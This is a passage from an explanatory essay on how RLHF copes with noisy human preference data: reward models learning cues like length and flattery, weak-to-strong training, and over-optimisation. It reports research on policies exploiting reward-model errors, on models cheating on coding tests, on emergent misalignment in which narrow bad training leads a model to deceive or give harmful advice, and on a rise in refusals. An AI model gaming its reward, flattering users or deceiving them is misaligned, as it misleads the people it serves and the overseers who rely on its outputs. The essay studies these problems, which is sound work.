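The share ranged from 93% on votes from Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. The low figure for HH-RLHF is awkward for the argument from quick judgements, because Anthropic told the HH-RLHF raters to follow their intuitions, so their choices ought to be among the easiest to explain with simple cues. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, because the autoencoder worked from a numerical summary of each answer, and even the full summary recovered only about half of the reward model's advantage on HH-RLHF. But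 the four features recovered less than the full summary did, so this limit doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. Their result therefore applies to questions where taste matters most, and we can't conclude that four cues would be enough to judge a proof.

In the Community Alignment dataset, some raters explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that at least one of the answer pair's four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. The features therefore capture some of the reasons raters give, though more than half of the matches could be chance.

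Raters in all the datasets tended to prefer direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting. In the Community Alignment dataset, answering directly raised a response's chance of being chosen by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. But the researchers estimate that 18% of the raters there preferred paragraphs.

Most other preferences depended on the dataset. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, while HH-RLHF raters disliked answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Combining such datasets could partly cancel out real preferences as well as errors.

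None of this evidence separates the effects of quick judgements from those of slow ones. That would require the same people to judge the same answers in a few seconds, then again after checking them. Two studies come fairly close. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people assessed legal work whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Comparing two pieces took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring one piece against a detailed list of criteria took 4.7. Comparison was better at recovering the quality differences, and people chose the better version 66.9% of the time. But the methods differ in more than speed, and two minutes is too long for a gut reaction. The better versions may also have been longer, which could have made them easier to spot.

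*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) is less favourable to quick impressions. One group of raters scored only the overall quality of answers. Another group first checked for specific kinds of error, and their overall scores tracked those errors more closely. The study treats this as a bias, because checking for certain errors had drawn the raters' attention to them. But if those errors matter to users, the result also means that raters give them too little weight when they judge only overall quality. People also tended to like longer answers, until the text became repetitive.

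### What reward models learn to score highly

If reward models learn from simple judgements, their scores should reflect simple cues. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) looked for such cues in a small reward model before and after it was trained on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every dialogue for 19 features, then calculated how much each feature added to the score.

Before this training, a harmless answer scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The number of points added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In this case, the comparisons shifted the scores away from style and towards harmlessness, which Anthropic wanted.

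The trained model still disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues may be too pessimistic in counting this as a failure of alignment, since even a perfect reward model would disagree with the wrong labels in HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo's labels fit this reading. They matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The two models could share a bias, so this doesn't prove that the humans were wrong.

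The most worrying evidence concerns length as a cue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with 7 billion parameters on three datasets: the WebGPT comparisons, votes from StackExchange, and RLCD, in which a language model deliberately wrote better and worse replies. They grouped answers of similar length to see how much of the gain in reward came from writing more. They also trained policies without a reward model, using a formula that gave the highest reward to answers that matched a fairly long target length.

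| Dataset | Share of reward gain due to longer answers | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| StackExchange | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The win rates are measured against the model before reinforcement learning. On all three datasets, rewarding length alone did about as well as using the reward model trained on the comparisons.

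The judges were language models that may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length formula raised the average answer from 100 tokens to only 118. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens but won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Padding and repetition would have moved the policy far from its starting point, so it may have had to lengthen answers by making them more descriptive. If so, a very crude reward can improve answers as long as something else keeps the text sensible.

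The WebGPT reward model had also learned mostly to reward length. When the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The StackExchange reward model had learned a good deal more than length, since the same balancing lowered its accuracy only from 70% to 62%.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on an online forum, describes cues inside a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Web addresses and the phrase "I don't know" lowered the score. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised the score. Telling users that they were right, which is related to sycophancy, also raised it.

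A commenter then counted these phrases in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen answer in 199, so Bai and colleagues' remark that raters often preferred replies with broken links must describe only some of the data. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The reward model had learned a real pattern in the raters' choices but applied it even where it made no sense.

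Another commenter asked whether preference learning was "really just that dumb". The post's author replied that the model was old and weak, and expected far fewer silly features in the reward model behind ChatGPT. The model may also have scored ordinary answers in a more sophisticated way and failed only on the artificial ones in the experiment. The author had examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in score, where crude cues may be especially common. Even in those pairs, the features didn't explain the whole difference.

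Newer reward models show a similar mixture. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of them, nine from the top twenty on RewardBench. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. One model gave its highest scores to "love" and "wonder", and another to "freedom". Slurs, violent words and fragments of code came last, as we would hope.

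But "homosexuals" was also near the bottom for one of the models. This is probably because words for minority groups appear mostly in rejected answers that are rude about them, so the reward model gives the words themselves low scores. In a search for the best and worst replies of several tokens, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring replies both to the prompt asking for the greatest thing ever and to the one asking for the worst.

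The ten models also disagreed with one another. When Christian and colleagues had them rank about 7,500 people, things and concepts, two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. A model agreed with the users of a public ranking website on the order of a pair about 65% of the time. One-word replies are far from normal chatbot answers, and the website's users aren't a representative sample. Still, if all reward models learned only the same few human cues, we would expect them to agree more often.

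### Preferring the larger model's answer

Preference data may be useful without any judgement of individual answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) generated two answers to each prompt, one from a small language model and one from an even smaller one, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. They then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that was about as good as the better of those two models.

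The model's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected answers from much stronger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Training on that data instead raised the score to 63.0. The simple rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. When the researchers relabelled their own data with GPT-4o, the score was 62.9, so changing the 19.5% of labels that GPT-4o disagreed with brought no overall benefit.

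Geng and colleagues argue that the model learns from the difference between the two answers, even if neither is very good. They prove this for a simplified setting in which every language model is a direction in space, and a better model points closer to the truth. Suppose the two answers come from weak models that overlap with the true direction by 0.3 and 0.2. Subtracting the weaker from the stronger leaves 0.1 in the right direction. The weak models' errors remain, but in a space with many dimensions they are mostly unrelated to the errors of the model being trained.

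In a smaller experiment, researchers took Llama-3.2-3B, which normally wrote about six bold section headings per answer, and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81, making almost every word a heading. When they instead trained it only to imitate the answers with three headings, it wrote about four. The comparisons had taught it that more headings were better without teaching it a limit.

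Larger models' answers don't always make useful data either. The benchmark score fell when the better answers came from a model with 72 billion parameters and the worse ones from models with 32 or 14 billion. The researchers suspect that both answers were so much better than the trained model's own that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour. The gain also depended on how much better the preferred answer was, up to a difference of about half a point on a five-point scale.

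These results support the idea that crude labels can be enough, but they are weak evidence about quick human judgements. A larger model's answers are better in many ways, including accuracy, whereas a hasty rater might notice only the tone.

### Is a reward model just a "vibe check"?

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in August 2024 that a reward model is "just a vibe check". In his view, it gives high scores to answers that raters tend to like, which is only a proxy for solving the user's problem. On this reading, raters judge by shallow cues, and RLHF works because relevance, clarity and reasonable length usually accompany quality.

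Karpathy's view and the more flattering account are hard to tell apart on ordinary answers, because both predict that the reward model will do well. They differ on answers where the cues don't match the quality. The penalties for web addresses and for the names of minorities fit Karpathy's view, and so does Movva and colleagues' finding that mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points on Community Alignment. The answers brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it, and the raters didn't seem to be against the environment itself. A reward model could still easily learn to penalise the topic everywhere.

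However, some reward models do more than a "vibe check". The one in SEAL came to depend less on eloquence and more on harmlessness, and reward models trained on StackExchange votes learned more than a preference for length. WorldPM's reward models also got better at spotting attractive but flawed answers as their training data grew, which they couldn't have done by learning only surface cues. How shallow the cues are seems to depend on the dataset and the model trained on it.

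A cue that the model learns from few labels also takes few labels to change, once somebody notices it. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes, and it picked the right answer on only 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, compared with 25% for guessing. The voters had preferred answers that complied with harmful requests. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on the rest of the test.

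## What the pretrained model already knows

A thousand reversed labels are too few to teach a network what a harmful request is, so the reward model that Movva and colleagues corrected could presumably recognise one already, and the new labels only changed whether complying raised or lowered the score. According to the third explanation of RLHF, most preference training works this way. The base model was trained on enough text to represent helpfulness, rudeness and honesty, so the comparisons only need to select among concepts it already has.

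Pretraining can't be the only reason RLHF works with noisy preference data, since Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with 900 comparisons and no pretraining. But a backflip is much easier to define than a good answer to any question a user might ask.

### A scoring layer on a pretrained network

Before a language model predicts the next word, it converts the text so far into a long list of numbers. A reward model passes these numbers to a scoring layer, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

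r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The h's are the numbers for a given prompt and answer, the w's are the weights, and d is usually in the thousands. Suppose rude text tends to produce a certain pattern in the h's. If raters reject rude answers to questions about cooking, training shifts the weights so that this pattern lowers the score. Rude answers about tax law will then score lower too, although no rater has seen one. The network had already learned the harder task of recognising rudeness on any subject during pretraining.

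Developers build reward models from language models because these already have the necessary understanding of text, according to *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026). There is also some direct evidence that pretrained models contain patterns that distinguish better answers from worse ones. *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) describes a way to find these patterns using pairs of better and worse answers that the model wrote itself. Steering the model along them improved its behaviour by up to 19.9%, without further training.

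In practice, developers usually adjust the whole network as well as the scoring layer. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much this adds on a set of language tasks, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. A scoring layer trained on correct labels, with the rest of the network frozen, was right 72% of the time. Adjusting the whole network raised this to 82%. Guessing gives about 50%, so the frozen network already supplied roughly two thirds of the improvement over guessing. These were classification tasks, though, and preferences between answers may be harder to predict from a frozen network.

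### Picking one rule out of a thousand

Suppose the base model can represent 1,000 rules for choosing between two answers, such as "pick the politer one" or "pick the one with more detail", and the raters follow one of them. Identifying that rule takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If the labels were always correct and we could choose pairs that split the remaining rules evenly, each label would halve the list, so ten labels would be enough.

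Real labels are noisy, and nobody chooses the pairs so carefully. Suppose 25% of labels flip at random and each wrong rule agrees with the right one on half of the pairs. After 100 labels, the right rule will match about 75 of them, give or take 4. A typical wrong rule will match about 50, and the best of the 999 wrong rules about 66. The right rule fits the labels best about 96% of the time. Without flips, 15 labels would give about the same success rate. Even with a million candidate rules, fewer than 200 noisy labels would be enough, because having a thousand times as many candidates only doubles the number of bits needed to identify the right one.

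Actual datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons or more. One reason is that a reward model has to weigh many concepts against each other, which takes more information than choosing a single rule. Another is that plausible rules often agree. For example, "pick the accurate answer" and "pick the answer that sounds confident" might agree on 95% of pairs, so only one label in 20 helps to tell them apart. If 25% of labels are flipped, it takes about 300 labels to choose correctly between these two rules 98% of the time. If the rules agree on every pair in the dataset, more labels of the same kind won't help.

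In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information is needed to adapt real models. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mostly brings it out. For tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions, the researchers looked for the shortest program, including any data or weights it contains, that would make a model perform the task to a given standard. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks, and the researchers conclude that a few kilobytes are often enough.

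This is roughly the amount of information in a preference dataset. At 0.2 bits each, Anthropic's 162,000 early comparisons contain about 4 kilobytes of information about which answer is better. But when a model had only been pretrained, reaching peak performance took megabytes or even gigabytes. The very short programs worked best on models that had already been trained further. So the idea that selection takes little information fits reasonable performance better than peak performance. Also, none of the three tasks involved judging answers.

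### Few labels, then none

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) prompted language models with 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant, followed by the user's request. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the models must have learned in pretraining how such an assistant would behave.

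Between pretraining and the final comparisons, Askell and colleagues also trained the model to tell better from worse text in millions of pairs from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia pairs, the worse text was vandalism that editors had reverted. The researchers then trained the model on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics. With only 500 pairs from these datasets, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped less.

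Simple labels of "good" and "bad" worked better than rankings in the extra stage, by about 5% with 500 pairs. The researchers suspect that a model has to unlearn a detailed ranking when the next task ranks things differently. Like WorldPM's transfer from mathematics forums to general chat, these results show that some of what a model learns about quality in one subject carries over to others. The model may have learned this in the extra stage rather than in ordinary pretraining, because the extra stage used millions of human judgements.

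Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using no human labels. Their method starts with a handful of examples labelled at random, typically eight, and adds or changes labels one at a time to raise the score

U = α × P − I

P measures how well the pretrained model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions (such as labelling A better than B and also B better than A), and α sets the balance between them. P is high when the labels all follow one concept that the model has, because the model can then predict each label from the rest, and low when the labels are random.

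On Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot replies, this method produced judgements that agreed with the majority of four human raters more often than training on human labels did. The researchers then used it to label 5,000 pairs and trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the result partly depends on what that model rewards. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used the same method for moral judgements and reached 71% to 75% accuracy, close to that of a reward model trained on human labels.

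This is the strongest evidence that pretraining supplies the concepts. The researchers still selected which concepts the model should apply, but they did it with a short instruction to judge which output was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" instead of the thousands of labels usually used.

The method failed when the preference was arbitrary. Wen and colleagues made a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. It did no better than guessing, because the idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Human comparisons are still necessary for preferences that people couldn't guess. Unsupervised methods can also fail to pick out a familiar concept when another is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026)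 built datasets in which some other feature stood out more than truthfulness, and none of the methods they tested worked reliably on them.

### Strong models with weak teachers

If labels only select a concept, a capable model should be able to learn from a teacher who often gets things wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by training a small model on correct labels, having it label new examples, and training a much larger model on those flawed labels. They measured the result as the share of the gap between the two models that the larger one recovered:

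share recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − small model's accuracy)

On ordinary language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. Larger models copied their teacher's mistakes less, even though they were trained to imitate the teacher and their size should have made that easier. A change to the training loss that reinforced the model's own confident predictions helped further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this change raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

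But the models did poorly at the task that matters most here, predicting the human comparisons OpenAI had collected for ChatGPT. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. If a small reward model had 60% accuracy and a large one could reach 70% with correct labels, recovering 10% of the gap would mean the large model reached 61% with the small model's labels. When the large model was much bigger than the small one, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once, because it had started to learn the small model's errors. First training the large model to predict the text of the answers, without any labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered. Also stopping training when accuracy peaked brought the share to between 30% and 40%, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

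Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling did so much worse. Perhaps ChatGPT's raters followed conventions, such as how cautious an assistant should be, that a model can't infer from general knowledge. A small model's mistakes also depend on the content of the answers, so they are more like shared errors than the random ones that careless clicks produce. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that random flips cancel, but it does suggest that pretrained knowledge gives a reward model little protection when the labels are wrong in a consistent way.

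A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) helps to explain the difference. For tasks where the model predicts a number, the strong model's error is at most the weak model's error minus the disagreement between the two. For example, if the weak model's error is 0.30 and the disagreement after training is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. The strong model improves on the weak one by failing to reproduce mistakes that don't fit its own concepts. If it reproduces all of them, the disagreement is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, likewise warn that fitting the weak labels too closely can undo the benefit.

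### Narrow training with broad effects

Selecting a concept should also affect behaviour far from the training examples. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with conversations about health and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution.

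The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health than a model with only ordinary training, and its average score across the 19 was 11 percentage points higher. On one that checks whether a model cheats on coding problems it can't solve honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The score on one evaluation got significantly worse.

In a related experiment, where the 5% covered many subjects, the model's refusal rate on the alignment evaluations rose from 13% to 24%. Refusing can look like good behaviour, but when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused, the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

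These rewards came from written criteria for each conversation, not from human comparisons, and the difference seems to matter. Seven of ten evaluations improved significantly with these criteria, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. A rater's quick judgement of which answer is nicer is probably closer to the general reward than to the detailed one. However, the ordinary training may already have rewarded helpfulness, in which case a little more of it would add nothing.

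Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model that learns a narrow form of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to give harmful advice or deceive people in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues produced it by training a model to give bad medical advice. As expected, the model's score on a health benchmark fell by 0.35, but its scores on three general alignment tests also fell, by 0.27 to 0.46.

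The same training did less damage to a model that had already had the beneficial training. Its scores on the three general tests fell by only 0.07 to 0.16. However, the comparison model had no earlier reinforcement learning, so a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection.

One explanation for both effects is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and later training selects one. A model that learns to give careless medical advice may be taking on a careless character, along with the rest of that character's behaviour. If so, the ease of selecting a character is a risk as well as an advantage. Random errors in preference data should do little harm of this kind because they don't favour any particular character, but a consistent error in one small part of the data might do much more.

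### Concepts that the comparisons don't separate

Reward models can also select the wrong concept when several fit the training data. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied this by training reward models on one kind of example and testing them on another, across 69 such distribution shifts. Most of their results come from a model with 30 billion parameters.

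Some results seem to strongly support the pretraining explanation. After training only on Python programming tasks, the reward model picked the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy visual puzzles, written out as text, carried over to much harder ones.

But in other tests, the answer that followed the instructions lacked something that usually goes with following them. In a simplified version of one, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often scored the answer in capitals higher. They also preferred accurate answers when the prompt asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise a character typical of internet text, such as a helpful person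 who would like $100, instead of checking whether the answer did what the prompt asked.

The reward model's choices also resembled those of a simpler method, which picks whichever answer is more probable under the base model. The reward model agreed with this method on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct answer on only 66%. The researchers suggest that features common in pretraining text are more prominent in the model and so easier for training to select, though they call their evidence weak.

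Larger models did better when the subject changed, but they did no better on average on the tests designed to separate similar concepts. The largest model is small by current standards, and ChatGPT wrote many of the test answers, so today's reward models may well do better. But the problem itself follows from the arithmetic of the thousand rules. If obeying the prompt and sounding like a helpful person online lead to the same choice on every training pair, the labels can't separate the two, and which one the model learns depends on the base model's tendencies.

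### Love and freedom

Base models from different developers have different tendencies. The same developer trained the two reward models that scored "love" and "freedom" highest in the question about the greatest thing ever, and it used the same preference data for both. The model that scored "love" highest was built on Google's Gemma, and the one that scored "freedom" highest was built on Meta's Llama.

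In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists use to study values. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and those based on Gemma to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words before any preference training.

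They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference, and even then a gap remained between each of these models and Alibaba's Qwen. In another developer's models, the gap was still large after more than 630,000 comparisons, although the developer had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

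A rough calculation shows how a bias can persist despite so much data. Suppose the base model favours one value over another by odds of 1,000 to 1, while the raters favour the other. If 25% of labels are flipped, it takes about 13 relevant labels on average to bring the odds to even. But if only one comparison in 5,000 involves a choice between those values, collecting those 13 labels takes about 65,000 comparisons. Such choices are rare because preference data mostly concerns whether answers are clear and useful.

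The study mostly used single words as answers, and a slight preference for "freedom" over "love" may never affect how a chatbot answers a question about onions. But if two companies can train reward models on the same comparisons and end up with different values, then what a reward model rewards also depends on something besides the comparisons.

### Do values generalise further than capabilities?

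Besides claiming that pretraining helps, some AI optimists argue that values are easier to learn than capabilities and will generalise further. They therefore expect AI systems' understanding of what people want to keep up as the systems become more capable.

The optimists base part of their case on RLHF itself. A reward model is often a small layer on top of a language model, and developers put far less effort into it than into the model's abilities, yet it works fairly well. The optimists also argue that people constantly write about their values, so a model that learns to predict text learns those values with little extra effort. They add that judging is easier than doing, as when young children know what they want long before they can get it.

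They also argue that uncertainty matters less for values. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it's bad and avoid it, whereas a system that acts in the world has to explore to learn what works.

The point about text is the strongest, and Wen and colleagues' results support it. The small scoring layer is weaker evidence, because it can be small only if the network underneath already computes most of what the score depends on. The argument from caution requires a reward model's confidence to fall when it is more likely to be wrong, but on the 15 hardest shifts that Clymer and colleagues tested, the confidence of ordinary fine-tuned reward models differed from their accuracy by about 37 percentage points.

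Sceptics reply that mistaken beliefs lead to errors that a model can notice and correct, but nothing comparable corrects mistaken values. For example, a flaw in the training data might teach a model that most answers involving logarithms start with the digit 2. When the model later designs a bridge, its calculations will contradict each other or its code will fail, and a capable model will track down the mistake. If another flaw teaches it to flatter people as well as help them, the flattery won't cause failures like these. The model may notice that it flatters people, but whether it tries to stop depends on the values it already has, including the mistaken ones.

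The sceptics also point out that almost any task rewards intelligence, even a badly designed one, while only carefully designed feedback rewards good values. If raters prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model that fits their choices best will be agreeable. Similarly, people try to stay calm in exams, where a racing heart no longer helps, because they want to pass. But they don't want to "correct" their use of contraception, even though it prevents the reproduction that the sex drive evolved to promote.

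The two sides are partly talking about different things. The optimists mainly show that a model can know what people value, while the sceptics deny that training will reliably make it act on that knowledge. A model could understand that flattery is insincere and still flatter people because training rewarded it. In RLHF, the optimists' argument applies best to the reward model, which only has to judge responses, and the sceptics' argument applies best to the policy. But the sceptics also have a point about reward models, since training can select the wrong concept even when the model knows the right one.

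Researchers could test the two positions by planting a false rule about logarithms and a taste for flattery in the same training data, equally strong at first, and then training models of increasing size on practical tasks whose feedback doesn't mention either. Optimists would expect flattery to fade as quickly as the false rule, and faster in more capable models, while sceptics would expect only the false rule to fade. For reward models, researchers could test whether larger ones are better at telling apart concepts that agree throughout the training data. Clymer and colleagues found no such improvement in models of up to 30 billion parameters, and Christian and colleagues found that the difference in values between Llama and Gemma tends to grow with model size.

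## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect reward

A reward model that has learned a slightly wrong concept can score most answers correctly but may still steer a policy badly wrong. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### The winner's score is too high

Suppose a chatbot writes 100 answers to the onion question and we keep the one the reward model scores highest. This is called best-of-N sampling, with N = 100. Let true quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and let each score be the true quality plus an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly.

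The winner's score will be about 3.5 on average, but its true quality only about 1.8. Quality and error vary equally, so if we know only their sum, our best guess is that each contributed half. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule, which for averages of zero is

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

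If the variance of the error were a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of the winner's apparent advantage would be real.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Independent errors that follow a bell curve make the search less effective but never harmful. As the search widens, the score becomes more misleading, but true quality keeps rising.

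Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 1,000, of ordinary quality, contains a phrase that adds 10 points to its score. This lowers the reward model's accuracy on random pairs by only about 0.05 percentage points, so a normal accuracy test would miss the flaw. The highest-scoring of 10 answers still has an average true quality of about 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 about 1.6. But 1,000 answers will probably include at least one with the phrase, and it will win, so the winner's average true quality drops to about 1.0.

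### A gold reward model and its imitators

Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall with human judges in 2020. As they optimised their summarising policy harder, people liked its summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model predicted further improvement. True quality forms an inverted U when plotted against KL divergence.

Asking people to judge every stage of training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called it the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold model's scores rose and then fell.

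The labels in this experiment had no noise, because they always favoured the answer with the higher gold-model score. Over-optimisation therefore doesn't require labelling errors. A reward model trained on a limited number of perfect labels still makes mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

gain from best-of-N = d(α − βd)

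gain from reinforcement learning = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors undo it. The gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at about 7.4 times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

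Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also improved gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the downturn mostly comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

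### What the KL budget can and can't do

A KL budget limits how far training can move the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had equal gold scores at any given distance from the starting point. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

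Developers therefore have to choose a limit on KL divergence that suits the reward model. The limit can be higher when the reward model is trained on more comparisons, but the law relating data to KL divergence implies that it should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but they still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

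Fresh comparisons can help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers divide training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new answers before each one, the final gain rises by βd log k. Four stages would add about 1.4βd. They assume that α and β stay the same throughout, which they didn't test. The new comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about the kinds of answer the policy has started to write, but they don't remove the ordinary loss from noise in the scores.

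### What noisy labels do to the policy

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) measured how much flipped labels harm the policy, which the experiments that tested only the reward model did not show. When they flipped 20% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF at random, the win rate of a policy trained with DPO fell from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness, with each tie counted as half a win.

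They also developed a method that trains two models side by side and drops from each one's training the pairs that the other fits worst. On Arena-Hard, a policy trained this way won 34% of contests against one trained with ordinary DPO and lost 28%. When 40% of the labels in both policies' training data were flipped, it won 51% and lost 14%. So ordinary DPO performed reasonably well at a moderate flip rate but much worse at a high one, as the data formula would suggest.

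The kind of comparison used to train the reward model also mattered. Zhang, Jing and colleagues sorted the original comparisons by how well a reward model learned them over several passes. They trained new reward models on each group, used those models to train policies, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with reference answers.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Helpfulness: won, lost | Harmlessness: won, lost |
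|---|---|---|
| Easy to fit | 41%, 22% | 64%, 18% |
| All pairs | 32%, 25% | 40%, 21% |
| Hard to fit, usually predicted wrongly | 20%, 30% | 34%, 20% |
| Unstable, predicted at about chance | 25%, 47% | 23%, 18% |

Training on a subset of easy pairs produced better policies than training on the full dataset. For helpfulness, the unstable pairs did even more damage than the pairs with apparently wrong labels. People also found it hard to tell apart the responses in many of the unstable pairs, so a reward model trained only on those pairs may have had little to learn except accidental details. But a reward model sorted the pairs, and the "hard" group probably includes unusual tastes as well as errors.

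### Rewards that are wrong 40% of the time

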